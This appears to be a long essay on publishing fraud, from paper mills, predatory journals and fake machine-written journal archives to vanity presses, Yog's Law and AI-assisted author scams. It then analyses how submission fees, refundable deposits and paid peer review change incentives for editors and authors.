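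Richardson and colleagues estimate that the number of suspected paper-mill articles doubles every 1.5 years, while the number of all articles doubles every 15. Over six years, that would mean 16 times as many suspect papers and about a third more papers in total. They acknowledge that some of the difference may come from people looking harder for suspect papers. Most of the data predate the widespread use of language models, so the mills were already growing fast when they had to pay people to write.

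### Are author fees to blame?

An APC doesn't by itself make a journal dishonest. BioMed Central charges authors and is generally sound, and PLOS ONE rejected Bohannon's fake paper. *What is wrong with MDPI* (2024) cites Björk and Solomon, who found that open-access journals had fewer citations than subscription journals, but that the gap largely disappeared after they controlled for discipline, journal age and publisher location. Citations are an imperfect test of honesty, but a general collapse of standards at open-access journals should have reduced them.

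Subscription publishing has had its own failures. In 2014, Springer and IEEE, an engineering society, withdrew more than 120 papers from conference proceedings they had been selling to libraries. SCIgen, a joke program that writes random computer science papers, had generated them. Between 2000 and 2005, Elsevier's Australian office put out publications that looked like medical journals but that drug companies had paid for. Neither is purely a case of readers paying, because conference authors usually pay to attend and the drug companies paid in place of authors. Still, a library subscription didn't guarantee that anyone had read the papers before publication.

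Subscriptions do seem to prevent journals that are worthless from cover to cover, because, as *What is wrong with MDPI* notes, it would be very hard to sell one to libraries. The closest thing to a before-and-after test is a Canadian journal, *Experimental & Clinical Cardiology*. An unknown company bought it, made it open access, introduced an APC of $1,200 and stopped peer review. The journal went from 63 articles in 2013 to over 1,000 in 2014, worth up to $1.2 million a year in fees. A subscription journal could have dropped peer review too, but it would have earned nothing extra from each additional paper. However, the owner changed at the same time as the fee, and an honest owner might have charged $1,200 and continued peer review.

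Career rules also brought the company customers, who were willing to pay because the journal was in Web of Science, a selective database whose papers many employers count. ARDA's changes of journal fit this explanation, because its customers lose interest once a paper no longer earns credit. In a survey of medical residents in southwest China that Richardson and colleagues cite, 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers, having others write papers for them or writing papers for others. Many customers pay a mill or a broker. Abolishing APCs would not end that trade, because a broker can bribe an editor at a journal that charges authors nothing.

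This evidence can't show how much author fees, cheap websites and promotion by counting papers each contributed, because all three spread over roughly the same years. The main studies were also limited to open-access publishing, where author fees are common. Beall set out to list open-access publishers, Bohannon tested open-access journals, and Shen and Björk sampled from Beall's list, so none of them could have found that subscription journals were just as bad. The evidence does support the narrower claim that author fees made it possible to profit from a journal with no readers, and that promotion rules made some researchers willing to pay to publish in one.

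### Lists of approved journals

An employer could count only articles in approved journals. This has an advantage over a list of suspect journals, because a new sham journal is excluded until it gets approved. In University of Colorado Boulder's *New AI tool identifies 1,000 'questionable' scientific journals* (2025), computer scientist Daniel Acuña compares the search for suspect journals to "whack-a-mole".

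India tried this nationally when its University Grants Commission (UGC), which regulates universities, drew up a list of approved journals for judging academics' work. Patwardhan and colleagues concluded that about 88% of the journals they assessed could be of low quality. They sampled only titles that universities had nominated, not those the UGC took from international databases, so the share for the whole list would have been lower. After widespread criticism, the UGC removed 4,305 titles. It later introduced a stricter list, UGC-CARE, which it discontinued in February 2025.

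The nominations look like the weak point. Universities wanted their staff's publications to count, so they had little reason to be strict. The DOAJ, by contrast, tightened its standards in 2015 and 2016 and made every journal apply again. It had listed many of the journals that accepted Bohannon's paper, but when Jain and Singh later searched it for OMICS journals, they found none. Such repeated checks take a lot of work, and the DOAJ relies on more than 100 volunteers.

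Acuña and colleagues built software to flag questionable journals. They trained it on about 13,000 journals that the Directory of Open Access Journals had approved and 2,500 that it had not, then ran it on some 15,200 open-access journals and got more than 1,400 flags. After experts reviewed a sample, the team estimated that about 350 of the flags were wrong, which leaves over 1,000 questionable journals. The warning signs included publishing an unusually large number of articles and having authors who cited themselves heavily.

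A quarter of such a program's flags are wrong. It can still help volunteers decide where to look first, but Acuña doesn't want it to make the final decision. Other detectors have done much worse. Šamárek and Martinek describe a test in which one classed 44 of 50 elite business journals as suspected predators. The visible clues are also becoming less useful. In the comparison of biomedical journals, 66% of the predatory websites had spelling errors on their home pages, against 6% of the reputable open-access ones. But *Journal indexation and predatory publishing* (2026) warns that generative AI can now produce a polished site with convincing editorial policies.

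A place on an approved list is also worth money, which is why somebody bought the cardiology journal and why others impersonate approved journals. Orduña-Malea describes fraudsters who posed as a journal's editors and persuaded Scopus to link to their copy of the journal's website. Removal is slow. Web of Science and Scopus each drop about a hundred journals a year, while Richardson and colleagues found roughly ten times as many journals publishing suspected paper-mill articles.

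An approved list is still useful to an author deciding where to send a paper, and would have ruled out OMICS. It works less well as a rule for promotions, because the reward for being listed then attracts the people it is supposed to exclude. Someone has to keep rechecking the listed journals, and honest new journals have to wait to be added.

### Fake journals with machine-written archives

A new journal starts with no papers to show. Fraudsters who copied real journals often filled this gap with plagiarised articles, but language models offer them an easier way. *“AI Slop” Papers Published Under Prominent Academics’ Names* (Asaf, 2026), an investigation for Times Higher Education, reports on three linked journals with American-sounding titles that have been publishing apparently machine-written papers under the names of real professors.

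Google Scholar notified Alan Said, a computer scientist at the University of Gothenburg, about a paper published under Said's name that Said had not written. It was on a plausible subject, AI and sustainability, but had no real content. Said complained to the company that had registered the journal's web address. The paper stayed online under another person's name, and two days later under a third. A sister journal had published dozens of papers under the names of well-known academics, including Fei-Fei Li and Stuart Russell. Several of them confirmed that they had not written the papers or agreed to the use of their names.

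All three web addresses date from 2026, yet the sites display archives that go back years. Two of the journals advertise a $200 fee for papers by five or more authors from outside India. Asaf doesn't report whether anybody has paid. Said worries that a new doctoral student might see a familiar name and conclude that it is fine to submit there.

Real names are also valuable to people who sell authorship. Retraction Watch's *A company named Springer that isn’t the publisher is offering authorship for sale* (2026) describes an email that the computer scientist Richard Fateman received in August. A business calling itself Springer Journals Online, unrelated to the publisher, offered him co-authorship of articles on their way to prestigious journals. An editor who received such a paper would see a real researcher's name on it.

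## What do vanity presses and reading fees show?

People have been selling false hopes of publication to writers of books and short stories for much longer than to academics. Those writers came to treat any request for money as a sign of fraud. Most researchers can't use this defence, because legitimate outlets such as BioMed Central and PLOS ONE also charge authors.

### Businesses whose customers are writers

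A vanity press is a publisher that earns its money from its writers rather than from readers. This may suit somebody who wants fifty bound copies of a family history. It does harm when the press lets writers believe that it picked their book for its quality and expects to sell it. Several other businesses also take writers' money. Two British writers' unions or Writer Beware have warned about each abuse in the table. Writer Beware is a group of volunteers who have tracked publishing scams since 1998, and the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA) covers its expenses.

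| Business | What the writer pays for | Common abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Vanity press | Publication | Poses as a selective publisher |
| "Hybrid" publisher | Publication, while also giving up some rights or profits | Puts in little money of its own |
| Agent who charges to read | An opinion on the manuscript | Asks for manuscripts it has no interest in |
| Contest with an entry fee | Judging | Never names a winner, or quietly keeps most of the fees |
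| Self-publishing service | Particular jobs, such as editing or a cover | Overcharges for marketing of doubtful value |

Hybrid publishers and self-publishing services are the easiest to confuse. The unions call a deal hybrid if the writer pays and the company also gets a licence of rights or a share of the profits, according to Books+Publishing's *UK investigation into hybrid publishing finds widespread dissatisfaction*. A self-publishing writer hires help, keeps the rights and can leave at any time. The names companies use are little help in telling the two apart. "Hybrid" originally described authors who published some books themselves and others through a mainstream house, according to McKenna's *Is it a steal?*. In Madhouse Manor's *Yog's Law* (2014), the novelist James Macdonald complained that vanity presses had started calling themselves self-publishing services without changing their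 methods or prices.

Two unions, the Society of Authors and the Writers' Guild of Great Britain, surveyed 240 writers with experience of hybrid deals and published the results in April 2022. The median writer paid £2,000 and received £68 in royalties. The median deal sold 67 books, including any the writers bought themselves. If the company cleared £5 a copy (an invented figure), those sales would bring it £335, about a sixth of what the writer paid. One writer who spent £2,300 got an ebook, 25 printed copies and a supply of posters, flyers and bookmarks.

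The unions' press release, *Writers' unions call for reform of the 'hybrid' / paid-for publishing sector* (European Writers' Council, 2022), states that 94% of writers who paid for publication lost money. That figure is based on 61 writers who reported a loss, so only about 65 of the 240 respondents seem to have answered the question. Writers with a grievance were also more likely to take part. Still, respondents named 91 companies, so a few bad companies can't account for the results. Only 36% were dissatisfied with their deal overall, which suggests some never expected to earn their money back.

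A vanity press can make money from authors without charging them a fee. PublishAmerica, which Writer Beware's *Case Studies* lists as a vanity publisher, paid its authors a $1 advance and made its money by selling them copies of their own books. In 2004 Macdonald and other science fiction writers tested its claim to be selective by submitting *Atlanta Nights*, a deliberately terrible novel with one chapter missing and another generated by a computer program. PublishAmerica accepted it, then withdrew the offer after the writers revealed the hoax.

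Author Solutions, a large seller of publishing packages, was respectable enough for Penguin's parent company to buy it for $116 million in 2012. Authors sued it in New York in 2013, alleging that it had misled them about its services. In 2015 the judge refused to let them sue on behalf of all its customers, and the parties settled. Penguin Random House sold the company soon afterwards.

### How reading fees came to mean fraud

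A literary agent sells books to publishers and usually keeps 15% of what the writer earns. Scott Meredith, a New York agent who represented Norman Mailer and Carl Sagan, also charged unknown writers to have their manuscripts read. McGrath's *The Slush Scam* reports that the fee rose from $10 in 1946 to $250 by 1986, and that fees brought in $800,000 in 1981. *Modern literary agent* (Phillips, 2020) reports that the service read more than 3,000 manuscripts in some years. When a new owner took over in 1993 and charged a flat $450, the fees covered the agency's overheads.

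Meredith had a reasonable defence. Publishers had mostly stopped reading work that came without an agent, and the fee gave unknown writers a way in. By the early 1990s, when the fee was $400, three readers wrote an opinion of each manuscript, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Literary Agents Putting on the Fee Bag*. But the agency also bought the names and addresses of would-be writers from literary magazines at 10 cents each, according to the newspaper's earlier *Eager to Read Your Pride and Joy*. An agency that charges for each reading profits from recruiting even hopeless submissions, and Meredith recruited them openly. Just over 25 writers went from the paid reading programme to the agency's client list, while hundreds or thousands paid for evaluations.

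Agents disagreed about reading fees. One of their two American associations banned them. The other, with about 100 members, only discouraged them and required members to disclose the terms in advance. Its vice-president, Denise Marcil, charged well under $100 and argued that agents now did much of the editing that publishers used to do. She received about 100 manuscripts a month and took on 10 to 12 new clients a year. A $50 fee on every manuscript would have brought in $60,000 a year, about 99% of it from writers the agency turned down. Timothy Seldes, who belonged to the stricter association, thought the usual abuse was charging to read manuscripts that the agent already considered hopeless.

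The two associations merged in 1991, and the ban became one of the first rules of the new Association of Authors' Representatives. Its code called reading fees "subject to serious abuse", as quoted in Writer's Digest's *Are Fee-Charging Agents Legit?*. The association had no power over agents who didn't join, and it investigated members only after a complaint. It said in Publishers Weekly's *AAR Position on Ethical Conduct of Members* (1997) that the heaviest penalty was expulsion.

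The rule helped writers anyway, because giving up reading fees is a credible signal that an agent can sell books. Such an agent loses little by living on commission, but one who can't sell books has no other income. Once the agents with good sales records had stopped charging, writers could recognize the rest by their fees, without knowing anything about publishing.

Writer Beware's *The Case Against Reading Fees* gave the fullest account of the ban's effects in 2010, when some agents proposed bringing the fees back. Victoria Strauss, who co-founded the group, recalled that reading fees were the most common literary scam in 1998 but had since almost disappeared, even among frauds. She credited the agents' associations, which had banned the fees. No one has counted such scams systematically, and warnings were also spreading online during those years, so the ban may deserve only part of the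 credit. Strauss also doubted that fees had ever screened out weak writers, because writers with unsaleable books are as confident as other writers.

Fraudsters also moved to other kinds of fees. Edit Ink, a New York editing business, charged about $5 a page. Bogus agents referred writers to it for 15% of the price, then rejected the edited manuscripts. A judge ordered Edit Ink to pay more than $5 million to an estimated 4,000 writers, or about $1,250 each, as The Village Voice reported in *Vanity Fare*. Its owners then pleaded poverty, according to Crispin's *Where Have You Gone, Bill Appell* (2006). In 2009 Florida's attorney general sued another supposed agency after more than 175 complaints. The agency sold critiques from $89 and other services for over $600, according to Writer Beware's *Florida Attorney General Files Suit Against Robert Fletcher / Writers' Literary Agency* (2009).

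### Yog's Law

A ban on one kind of fee doesn't stop people from charging another, so writers adopted a broader rule. Macdonald ran a discussion board on GEnie, an online service that predated the web, under the name "Yog Sysop". He posted the rule there that money flows towards the writer, and it became known as Yog's Law. The Writer in Black's *Indie Publishing and "Yog's Law"* (2014) gives another version, that the only place a writer signs a cheque is on the back. An agent's commission doesn't break the rule, because the agent takes it out of money the writer has earned.

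Self-publishing is harder to fit under the rule, since the writer pays for everything. In Madhouse Manor's *On Not Being Scammed* (2014), Macdonald replied that a self-publishing writer is both publisher and author, and that the publisher should still set aside royalties for the author. The novelist John Scalzi preferred to add a second rule. In *Yog's Law and Self-Publishing* (2014), he wrote that self-publishing writers may spend money but must control both the money and the rights. His rule distinguishes quite well between hiring a copy editor and paying a hybrid publisher.

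Connolly, in *John Scalzi's take on Yog's Law*, objected that the law was powerful because it was simple, and that it became less useful once writers had to consider which role they were spending money in. The law had saved Connolly as a novice looking for any way into publishing. The objection matters for submission fees too, because every exception to the law requires writers to know more. Wyrdsmiths' *Money Flows to the Writer* (2006) already makes an exception for writing contests. It accepts that a few honest contests charge for entry, but advises writers to avoid any that do unless they know the contest is legitimate, which beginners are the least likely to know.

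SFWA applied the law to magazines in 2017, after several had considered charging for submissions or feedback, or favouring contributors who subscribed. In *SFWA Statement on Magazines and the Monetization of Writers*, its president, Rambo, condemned any magazine that lets a writer's payment affect how it treats a submission, or implies that payment will. Even with a flat fee, the editor reads only the stories whose writers have paid, though a magazine could argue that such a fee favours nobody. The statement suggested that magazines raise money through crowdfunding, subscriptions and donations instead.

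### PageTurner and the impersonators

PageTurner Press and Media claimed to be a Californian publisher, but its sales staff worked from a call centre in the Philippines. From 2017 to 2024, they told American writers, most of them elderly, that a publisher or film studio had chosen their book. They then told the writers to pay for services, or taxes and transaction fees, before the deal could go ahead. PageTurner's head, Michael Sordilla, pleaded guilty in May 2026 and agreed to repay victims at least $48.7 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Defendant Pleads Guilty in $48 Million Nationwide Book Publishing Scam*.

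The court papers list 893 victims, who lost an average of about $55,000. Writer Beware's *Karma's a Bitch* (2025, since updated) reports that the sums due range from $150 to more than $1.5 million. It also notes that another defendant, like many people in such schemes, began as a sales representative at Author Solutions. After the arrests, a fake law firm offered to represent PageTurner's victims for $1,200.

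The victims may recover little. Investigators seized just over $6 million, about an eighth of the losses, and Sordilla had most of the rest moved to the Philippines. The plea agreement recommends 33 months in prison, and Sordilla had been in custody since December 2024. In *Can a Flawed US Legal System Discourage Fraud?*, Bertrand argues that such a short sentence gives Sordilla no reason to find the money, and proposes making early release depend on repayment. Punishment this late does little to protect writers, so they need a way to recognise the fraud before they pay. The prosecutor warned that "legitimate publishers and filmmakers do not demand upfront fees", which is close to Yog's Law.

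PageTurner needed dozens of callers, but in the summer of 2025 Writer Beware began to hear of schemes that used language models to write to authors. *Return of the Nigerian Prince Redux* (Writer Beware, 2025) describes emails that praised a writer's book in such detail that the sender seemed to have read it, then offered marketing for a few hundred dollars. In *Writer Beware Marketing Scams Tsunami of Thievery*, Kallmaker counted 19 such emails in 24 days, along with seven from fake book clubs that wanted tips for their reviewers.

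According to Writer Beware's *Not Simon & Schuster* (2026), somebody posing as the publisher Simon & Schuster wrote to Strauss in February 2026. Strauss replied as a first-time author and sent a synopsis, in bad verse, of a fantasy novel of 593,750 words, several times the usual length. Within hours the impostor offered a $500,000 advance and a long publishing plan. The impostor then asked how Strauss would like to pay. The first price was $200 to $500, and later emails offered packages costing $1,500 to $15,000.

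In another version, one person poses as an editor at a major publisher, the agent the editor recommends, and the freelance editor the agent says the writer must hire. By June 2026 Strauss was receiving two or three reports a day of this version, which Writer Beware's *The Editor Impersonation Scam* calls its most-reported fraud. In August, Writer Beware's *Production Companies, Literary Agents, Foreign Languages* reported fake film producers and the first such emails in German.

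These writers have much the same problem as the editors in the first section. A detailed, fluent letter about a book used to show that the sender had put effort into it, but now it shows almost nothing. Yog's Law still works because it doesn't depend on the quality of the letter. A fraud can imitate a publisher's name, style and paperwork, but eventually has to ask the writer for money.

### The argument over a dollar

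After *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions in February 2023, the online magazine MetaStellar asked other science fiction and fantasy editors what they thought of charging a small fee. Fran Eisemann of *Cosmic Roots and Eldritch Shores* favoured $1, to help show that the sender was a real person submitting their own work. Writers in difficulty could ask for a waiver, which Eisemann thought spammers would seldom bother to do, and the magazine could spend the money on stories. A $1 fee on each of the 14,805 stories *Clarkesworld* received in 2025 would have paid for about 25 stories of 5,000 words, if it had deterred nobody.

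Eisemann also thought Yog's Law came from a time when magazines made profits and some exploited writers. Many editors now work for nothing or lose money. That is a fair point about editors' motives, but a novice can't tell what those motives are, and frauds also claim to do the work for love.

Most of the other editors opposed the fee. Morris Allen of *Metaphorosis*, who also writes, said that paying $1 per submission would leave little profit from selling stories. Someone who sends a story to 50 magazines before it sells would pay $50, which matters little if the story earns $600 but could take most of a small magazine's payment. Graham Thomas Wilcox of *Old Moon Quarterly* was receiving more stories from Nigeria and Ukraine, where writers can have trouble with PayPal and similar services. Fred Coppersmith of *Kaleidotrope* cited currency conversion and the extra work of matching payments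 to stories, and doubted that a fee would stop machine-written submissions.

Paying a dollar is also weak proof that a submitter is a real person, since it shows only that someone has a working card, which may be stolen. *AI Is Fueling a Science Fiction Scam* (Burke, 2024) reports that Neil Clarke feared a fee would bring card fraud to *Clarkesworld*. Going by the earlier arithmetic, a fee could still deter spammers by making each submission lose money on average, but it wouldn't prove who wrote the story.

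The fee's reputation may be a bigger obstacle than its cost. Wilcox said almost all authors in the field see fees as disreputable and refuse to pay them, so a new magazine that charged them would fail. Selena Middleton, who runs Stelliform Press, would not pay even $1 outside a very prestigious contest. Clarke expected many authors to leave even if the magazine waived the fee for them. Experienced writers presumably know Yog's Law best, so a fee could drive them away while newcomers who had never heard of the law kept paying. These predictions came from people who already disliked fees, and no science fiction magazine seems to have tested them by charging a fee and publishing the results.

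Many literary magazines, which publish poetry and fiction outside the popular genres, charge a reading fee of about $3 and remain respected, so a fee need not ruin a reputation. Burke reports that these magazines had generally escaped the flood of machine-generated submissions as of late 2024, but this is poor evidence that a $3 fee keeps spam out. Burke gives other possible reasons, including short submission periods and, at a few magazines, a rule that work must come by post. Many of the magazines also pay writers little or nothing, so they were unlikely targets for people after quick money.

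Reading fees are better evidence of what writers will tolerate. Much like academics, many literary writers earn their living by teaching, and a good publication can help them get a post even if the magazine pays nothing. For a writer who needs the income, a $3 fee is a serious cost. If each magazine accepts one submission in a hundred, the writer pays an average of $300 in fees for each acceptance. Joy Lanzendorfer warned in The Atlantic in 2015 that if every publication charged, only people with other jobs would be able to write. RealClearBooks' *The Rise of the Submission Industrial Complex* (2025) repeats the warning.

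### When honest gatekeepers start charging

Yog's Law (money should flow toward the author) is a crude test. By that test, a respected poetry magazine that charges a reading fee is a fraud, and PublishAmerica would have passed, at least until the author started buying copies. But a beginner can apply it in seconds without knowing anyone's reputation, and it is useful as long as few honest gatekeepers charge.

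Suppose a new writer deals with 100 frauds, who all ask for money, and 100 honest gatekeepers, five of whom do. About 95% of the requests for money then come from frauds, and a writer who refuses them all misses only five honest opportunities. If 50 of the honest gatekeepers charge, the frauds' share of requests falls to 67%, and refusing means giving up half of the honest market. If they all charge, a request for money no longer helps the writer tell frauds from honest gatekeepers. Each magazine that introduces a fee gets the money and perhaps a shorter queue, but it also weakens a warning sign for writers who may never have sent it a story.

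Writers could switch to a narrower rule, such as paying no more than $3 and only to magazines they approached themselves. That would still rule out PageTurner and the fake Simon & Schuster. But frauds could adapt by advertising for submissions at $3, then making a more expensive offer to people who paid. Writers would also have to remember the conditions while reading a letter that promises half a million dollars.

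The agents' association, now the Association of American Literary Agents, has also made exceptions. It used to forbid members to sell editing, but in 2022 it allowed them to sell it to writers they didn't represent. Locus' *Publishing News* (2022) quotes its acknowledgement that many agents struggled to live on commissions. An agent who later took on such a writer had to refund the editing fee. Under a revised code that took effect on 1 September 2026, the agent and writer may instead agree on what happens to the money. Writer Beware's *The AALA Makes Significant Updates to Its Canon of Ethics* (2026) points out that few writers with an offer of representation will argue. The code also lets agents sell services such as marketing and web design to their own clients, though they can't make representation depend on the purchase.

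Reading fees remain banned. Strauss worries that the other changes will bring back agents who live off fees and lure writers with the hope of representation. Nobody has yet shown that the 2022 changes led to more fraud, and the association might lose its members if it forbade what many agents already do. But "never pay an agent" is no longer a complete rule, even with the association's own members. A writer now has to ask what the payment is for and who suggested it.

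Academic authors already have to ask such questions, because some honest journals charge too. If *International Development Planning Review* had charged authors, its editors might have mistaken the emails that exposed its impostor for routine billing questions.

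## Can a fee be designed so that cheating does not pay?

Researchers can't treat every request for money as fraud, so they have to look at the terms of the payment. A journal can collect the same $200 on submission or months later, return it to some authors, or pass it to someone else. Each choice changes who submits and how a dishonest journal owner could profit.

| Contract | Whom it deters | What it rewards the gatekeeper for | Who can check |
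|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee on entry | Authors with poor odds or no cash | Attracting submissions and not reading them | Referees, who know whether they wrote a report |
| APC | Authors without a grant, but few with poor odds | Accepting papers | Readers, or a tester who sends in a bad paper |
| Fee refunded on acceptance | Authors with poor odds or no cash | Rejecting papers | A tester who sends in a good paper |
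| Deposit forfeited only for junk | Senders of junk, and authors who fear a mistake | Calling honest work junk, if it keeps the money | An appeal panel that rereads the paper |
| Deferred fee | Authors with poor odds, if the journal can collect | The same as a flat fee | The same people as for a flat fee |
| Fee passed to referees | The same people as a flat fee | Very little, but referees gain by writing hasty reports | An editor who reads the reports |
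| Fee paid to a third party | The same people as a flat fee | Nothing, unless some of the money comes back | Anyone who can see the third party's accounts |

### Paying later, or getting the money back

Fourie compares several of these contracts from the author's side. A fee due later, whatever the decision, deters the same people as a flat fee at submission, as long as it has the same value in today's money and the journal can collect it. At 5% interest, $105 due in a year has the same effect as $100 now. Delaying the fee also lets authors who are short of cash submit.

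Collecting the money is harder. *ReviewCoin* (2025), a proposal for paying conference reviewers in a special currency, would at first let authors borrow the submission fee if they promise to review in return. If they break the promise, the conference withdraws their paper, but by then it owes payment to the paper's reviewers. Withdrawal would worry a researcher with a career at stake, but someone sending machine-written papers under invented names would lose nothing.

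A journal could also refund the fee after a desk rejection, since no referee has read the paper. Fourie points out that authors then face different prices, depending on how likely they think a desk rejection is. With a $100 fee, an author who puts the chance at 70% expects to pay $30, and one who puts it at 20% expects to pay $80. So the expected fee is lowest for the papers the journal most wants to discourage. The journal also earns more if it sends hopeless papers to unpaid referees instead of desk-rejecting them.

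Mu (2025), in *Hidden Actions and Hidden Information in Peer Review*, credits Leslie (2005) and Heintzelman and Nocetti (2009) with a different proposal, to refund the fee on acceptance. Submitting is then worthwhile when

$$pV > c + (1-p)f$$

If the prize is $5,000, a paper costs $5 to produce and the fee is $100, an author breaks even with a 2.06% chance of acceptance when the fee is refunded on acceptance, against 2.1% when it is not. With the refund, an author with an even chance of acceptance expects to pay only $50 in fees. The refund therefore helps strong authors and encourages hardly any more weak ones to submit. It doesn't help authors who can't afford the $100 upfront.

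But a journal that refunds the fee on acceptance earns its fees only from rejections. In the earlier example, a journal received 1,000 papers, 100 of them sound, charged $200 per submission and spent $100 on each proper review. With refunds, an honest journal would keep $80,000. It would gain $200 for every sound paper it turned down, and it would keep $200,000 if it rejected everything unread. A journal that published nothing would soon run out of submitters, so a dishonest owner would have to accept some papers. But outsiders would hardly notice if a journal that already rejects nine papers in ten turned down ten more good ones.

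An APC can offset this temptation. In *Is It Time to (Finally) Get Serious about Submission Charges?* (2020), Roy Kaufman of the Copyright Clearance Center, which licenses published work, suggested that journals could credit the submission fee towards the APC. If a journal charges a $200 submission fee and a $500 APC, an author whose paper is accepted pays another $300. If editing and hosting the paper also cost $300, the journal keeps $200 whether it accepts or rejects. With an APC of $2,000, it would make $1,500 more by accepting. Outsiders would need to know the journal's costs to tell whether its APC favoured either decision. With either APC, the journal would still save money by skipping the review.

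### Deposits and the attention bond

A refundable deposit can cost spammers more than honest writers, whereas a flat fee costs both the same. The author gets the deposit back after an ordinary rejection and loses it only if the editor decides that the submission was junk. If an editor would call a spammer's story junk nine times in ten and an honest writer's story junk once in a hundred, a $20 deposit costs the spammer $18 on average and the honest writer 20 cents.

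A journal that keeps forfeited deposits has a financial incentive to call more papers junk. Suppose the deposit is $200 and 300 of the 900 unsound papers in the example are junk. If the journal labels papers honestly, it keeps $60,000, which doesn't cover the $100,000 it spends on reviewing. It could keep another $120,000 by calling the other 600 junk as well.

*An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposes an "attention bond" for email, which has the same problem. Strangers must deposit at least the amount the recipient has set before a message gets through. After reading the message, the recipient alone decides whether to keep the money or return it. People the recipient already knows can write for free. The bond is meant to make senders do the sorting, because they know what is in their messages.

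Recipients who think only of themselves set the price too high. In the simplest version of the model, they keep every bond, and the bond that suits them best is

$$b^{+} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(S + b^{*})$$

where $S$ is the most that any sender stands to gain after paying to send the message. The other term, $b^{*}$, is the best bond for senders and recipients taken together, which equals the cost of reading a message minus its average value to the reader. Suppose senders' gains are spread evenly between nothing and $100, reading a message costs the recipient $10, and the average message is worth $2. The best bond overall is $8, which deters 8% of senders. The recipient does best by charging $54, which deters 54%. A leading journal is in a similar position, because authors have a lot to gain from it and few substitutes.

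A recipient who wanted to profit from bonds would not always punish the worst senders. In the model, the most profitable policy is to keep bonds more often when senders have more to gain, as well as when their messages are worth less. A journal that followed this policy would more often keep deposits from authors who badly needed to publish.

Loder and colleagues suggest that recipients might still return bonds because they may be competing for senders, want a reputation for fairness, or later have to post bonds themselves. These reasons are weaker for editors. A journal can't build a reputation for returning deposits unless authors can see how often it keeps them, and authors seldom have a chance to charge editors.

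Loder and colleagues briefly mention a more promising idea, which is to give forfeited deposits to someone other than the person who decides what is spam. An editor who had to send them to a charity would gain nothing by calling an honest paper junk, but would also gain nothing by penalising real junk, and might return every deposit to avoid arguments. The journal would also need another way to pay for reviewing. And the charity must not pay the editor a kickback, as Edit Ink did to the agents who sent it customers.

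Alex Thevaranjan of Syracuse University favoured an email scheme in which an intermediary holds the sender's bond until the recipient has judged the message. Applied to journal submissions, this would stop a sham journal from collecting deposits and disappearing. But a journal that received forfeited deposits would still profit from false accusations against authors.

John Levine objected in *Attention Bonds* (Internet and e-mail policy and practice, 2008) that attaching money to email would invite new frauds. Scammers could trick people into writing to them and keep the bonds, or set up a bank that vouched for bonds and never paid. Lim's *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam* (2008) raised the problem of hijacked computers, which could presumably spend their owners' money. Levine also doubted that any payment system could handle so many tiny transactions, but a magazine that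 gets 15,000 stories a year doesn't have that problem. The first fraud would easily work on people submitting papers, since a sham journal could advertise for papers and keep the deposits. Levine's concern about poor countries applies to submissions too. He wrote that a two-dollar bond would take much of a week's disposable income from somebody at an internet café in Ghana, who probably had no bank account to pay it from.

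A journal that keeps an author's deposit should be able to prove the author's fault to an outsider, whereas email recipients can call anything they dislike spam. The journal can prove that references are invented, text is copied or authors don't exist, but not that an argument is dull. A deposit that authors lose only for provable faults could deter some of the people who send plagiarised stories or fabricated papers. It would do little to deter honest researchers from submitting correct but unimportant work, because they would always get their money back.

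Authors who lose a deposit unfairly need a way to appeal, and charging for appeals can deter weak ones. In Mu's model, an author whose paper is rejected can pay the journal to judge it again. Suppose good papers pass this second judgment 60% of the time and bad ones 10%. If authors know which kind they have written, any price between 10% and 60% of what publication is worth to them will attract appeals only for good papers. But a journal that kept these payments could sell more appeals by rejecting more good papers. *ReviewCoin* avoids this by refunding the author when an appeal succeeds and taking the money from the referee whose report was at fault.

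### Paying referees from the fee

A journal that passes its fees on to referees no longer profits from papers it doesn't read. What each referee gets depends on how many reports the average submission needs. Fourie gives the payment per report as

$$w = \frac{f}{qk}$$

where $f$ is the fee, $q$ is the share of submissions that go to referees and $k$ is the number of completed reports on each of those. If half the submissions go out and each gets two reports, a $100 fee pays $100 a report. If three in ten go out, it pays $167. A journal that sends out 80% and wants 2.5 reports on each can pay only $50.

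Under this arrangement, people whose papers are desk-rejected pay for reports on other people's work, so the more of these papers the fee deters, the less it raises for referees. Suppose a journal with 1,000 submissions and a $100 fee desk-rejects half of them and gets two reports on each of the rest. If the fee then deters 250 of the hopeless papers, the journal collects $75,000 instead of $100,000 for the same 1,000 reports, and the payment per report falls from $100 to $75.

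The AI conference IJCAI-ECAI 2026 charges $100 a paper but exempts authors who submit only one. Its *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) promises to spend all the proceeds on reviewers. They receive registration discounts rather than cash, and the discounts are worthless to anyone who doesn't attend. IJCAI's *PPI Reviewer Benefits* sorts reviewers into gold, silver and bronze tiers, and they qualify for gold only if they finished every stage on time and took on extra papers. Unspent money goes to reviewers at later conferences. The organisers therefore keep control of the money and decide who has earned it.

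Two journals have tested paying referees. *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, by Cotton, Alam and colleagues, describes a trial at *Critical Care Medicine* from September 2023 to March 2024. The journal alternated every two weeks between offering referees $250 and offering them nothing. *Biology Open* signs up referees in advance. According to *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025), from EASE, an association of science editors, the journal began in 2024 with 20 manuscripts and 80 referees, who received either £220 a manuscript or a retainer of £600 a quarter. In 2025 it extended the £220 payment to most submissions, and withheld it if a report was late or poor. The *Biology Open* figures below are for 2025 and come from Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days*.

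| | *Critical Care Medicine*, unpaid | *Critical Care Medicine*, $250 | *Biology Open*, unpaid | *Biology Open*, £220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invitations accepted | 48% | 53% | 23% | 67% |
| Invitations that led to a review | 42% | 50% | about 20% | about 66% |
| Time taken | 12 days a review | 11 days a review | 37.7 working days to a decision | 5.5 working days to a decision |

At *Critical Care Medicine*, offering to pay referees slightly raised the number of completed reviews, and editors rated paid and unpaid reports equally good. Most of the paid referees would have written a report for nothing, so the journal spent about $1,600 for each review it wouldn't otherwise have had. Cotton and colleagues estimate that paying for every review would cost the journal nearly $150,000 a year. They also cite an experiment at an economics journal, where a $100 gift card cut the median review time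 by eight days.

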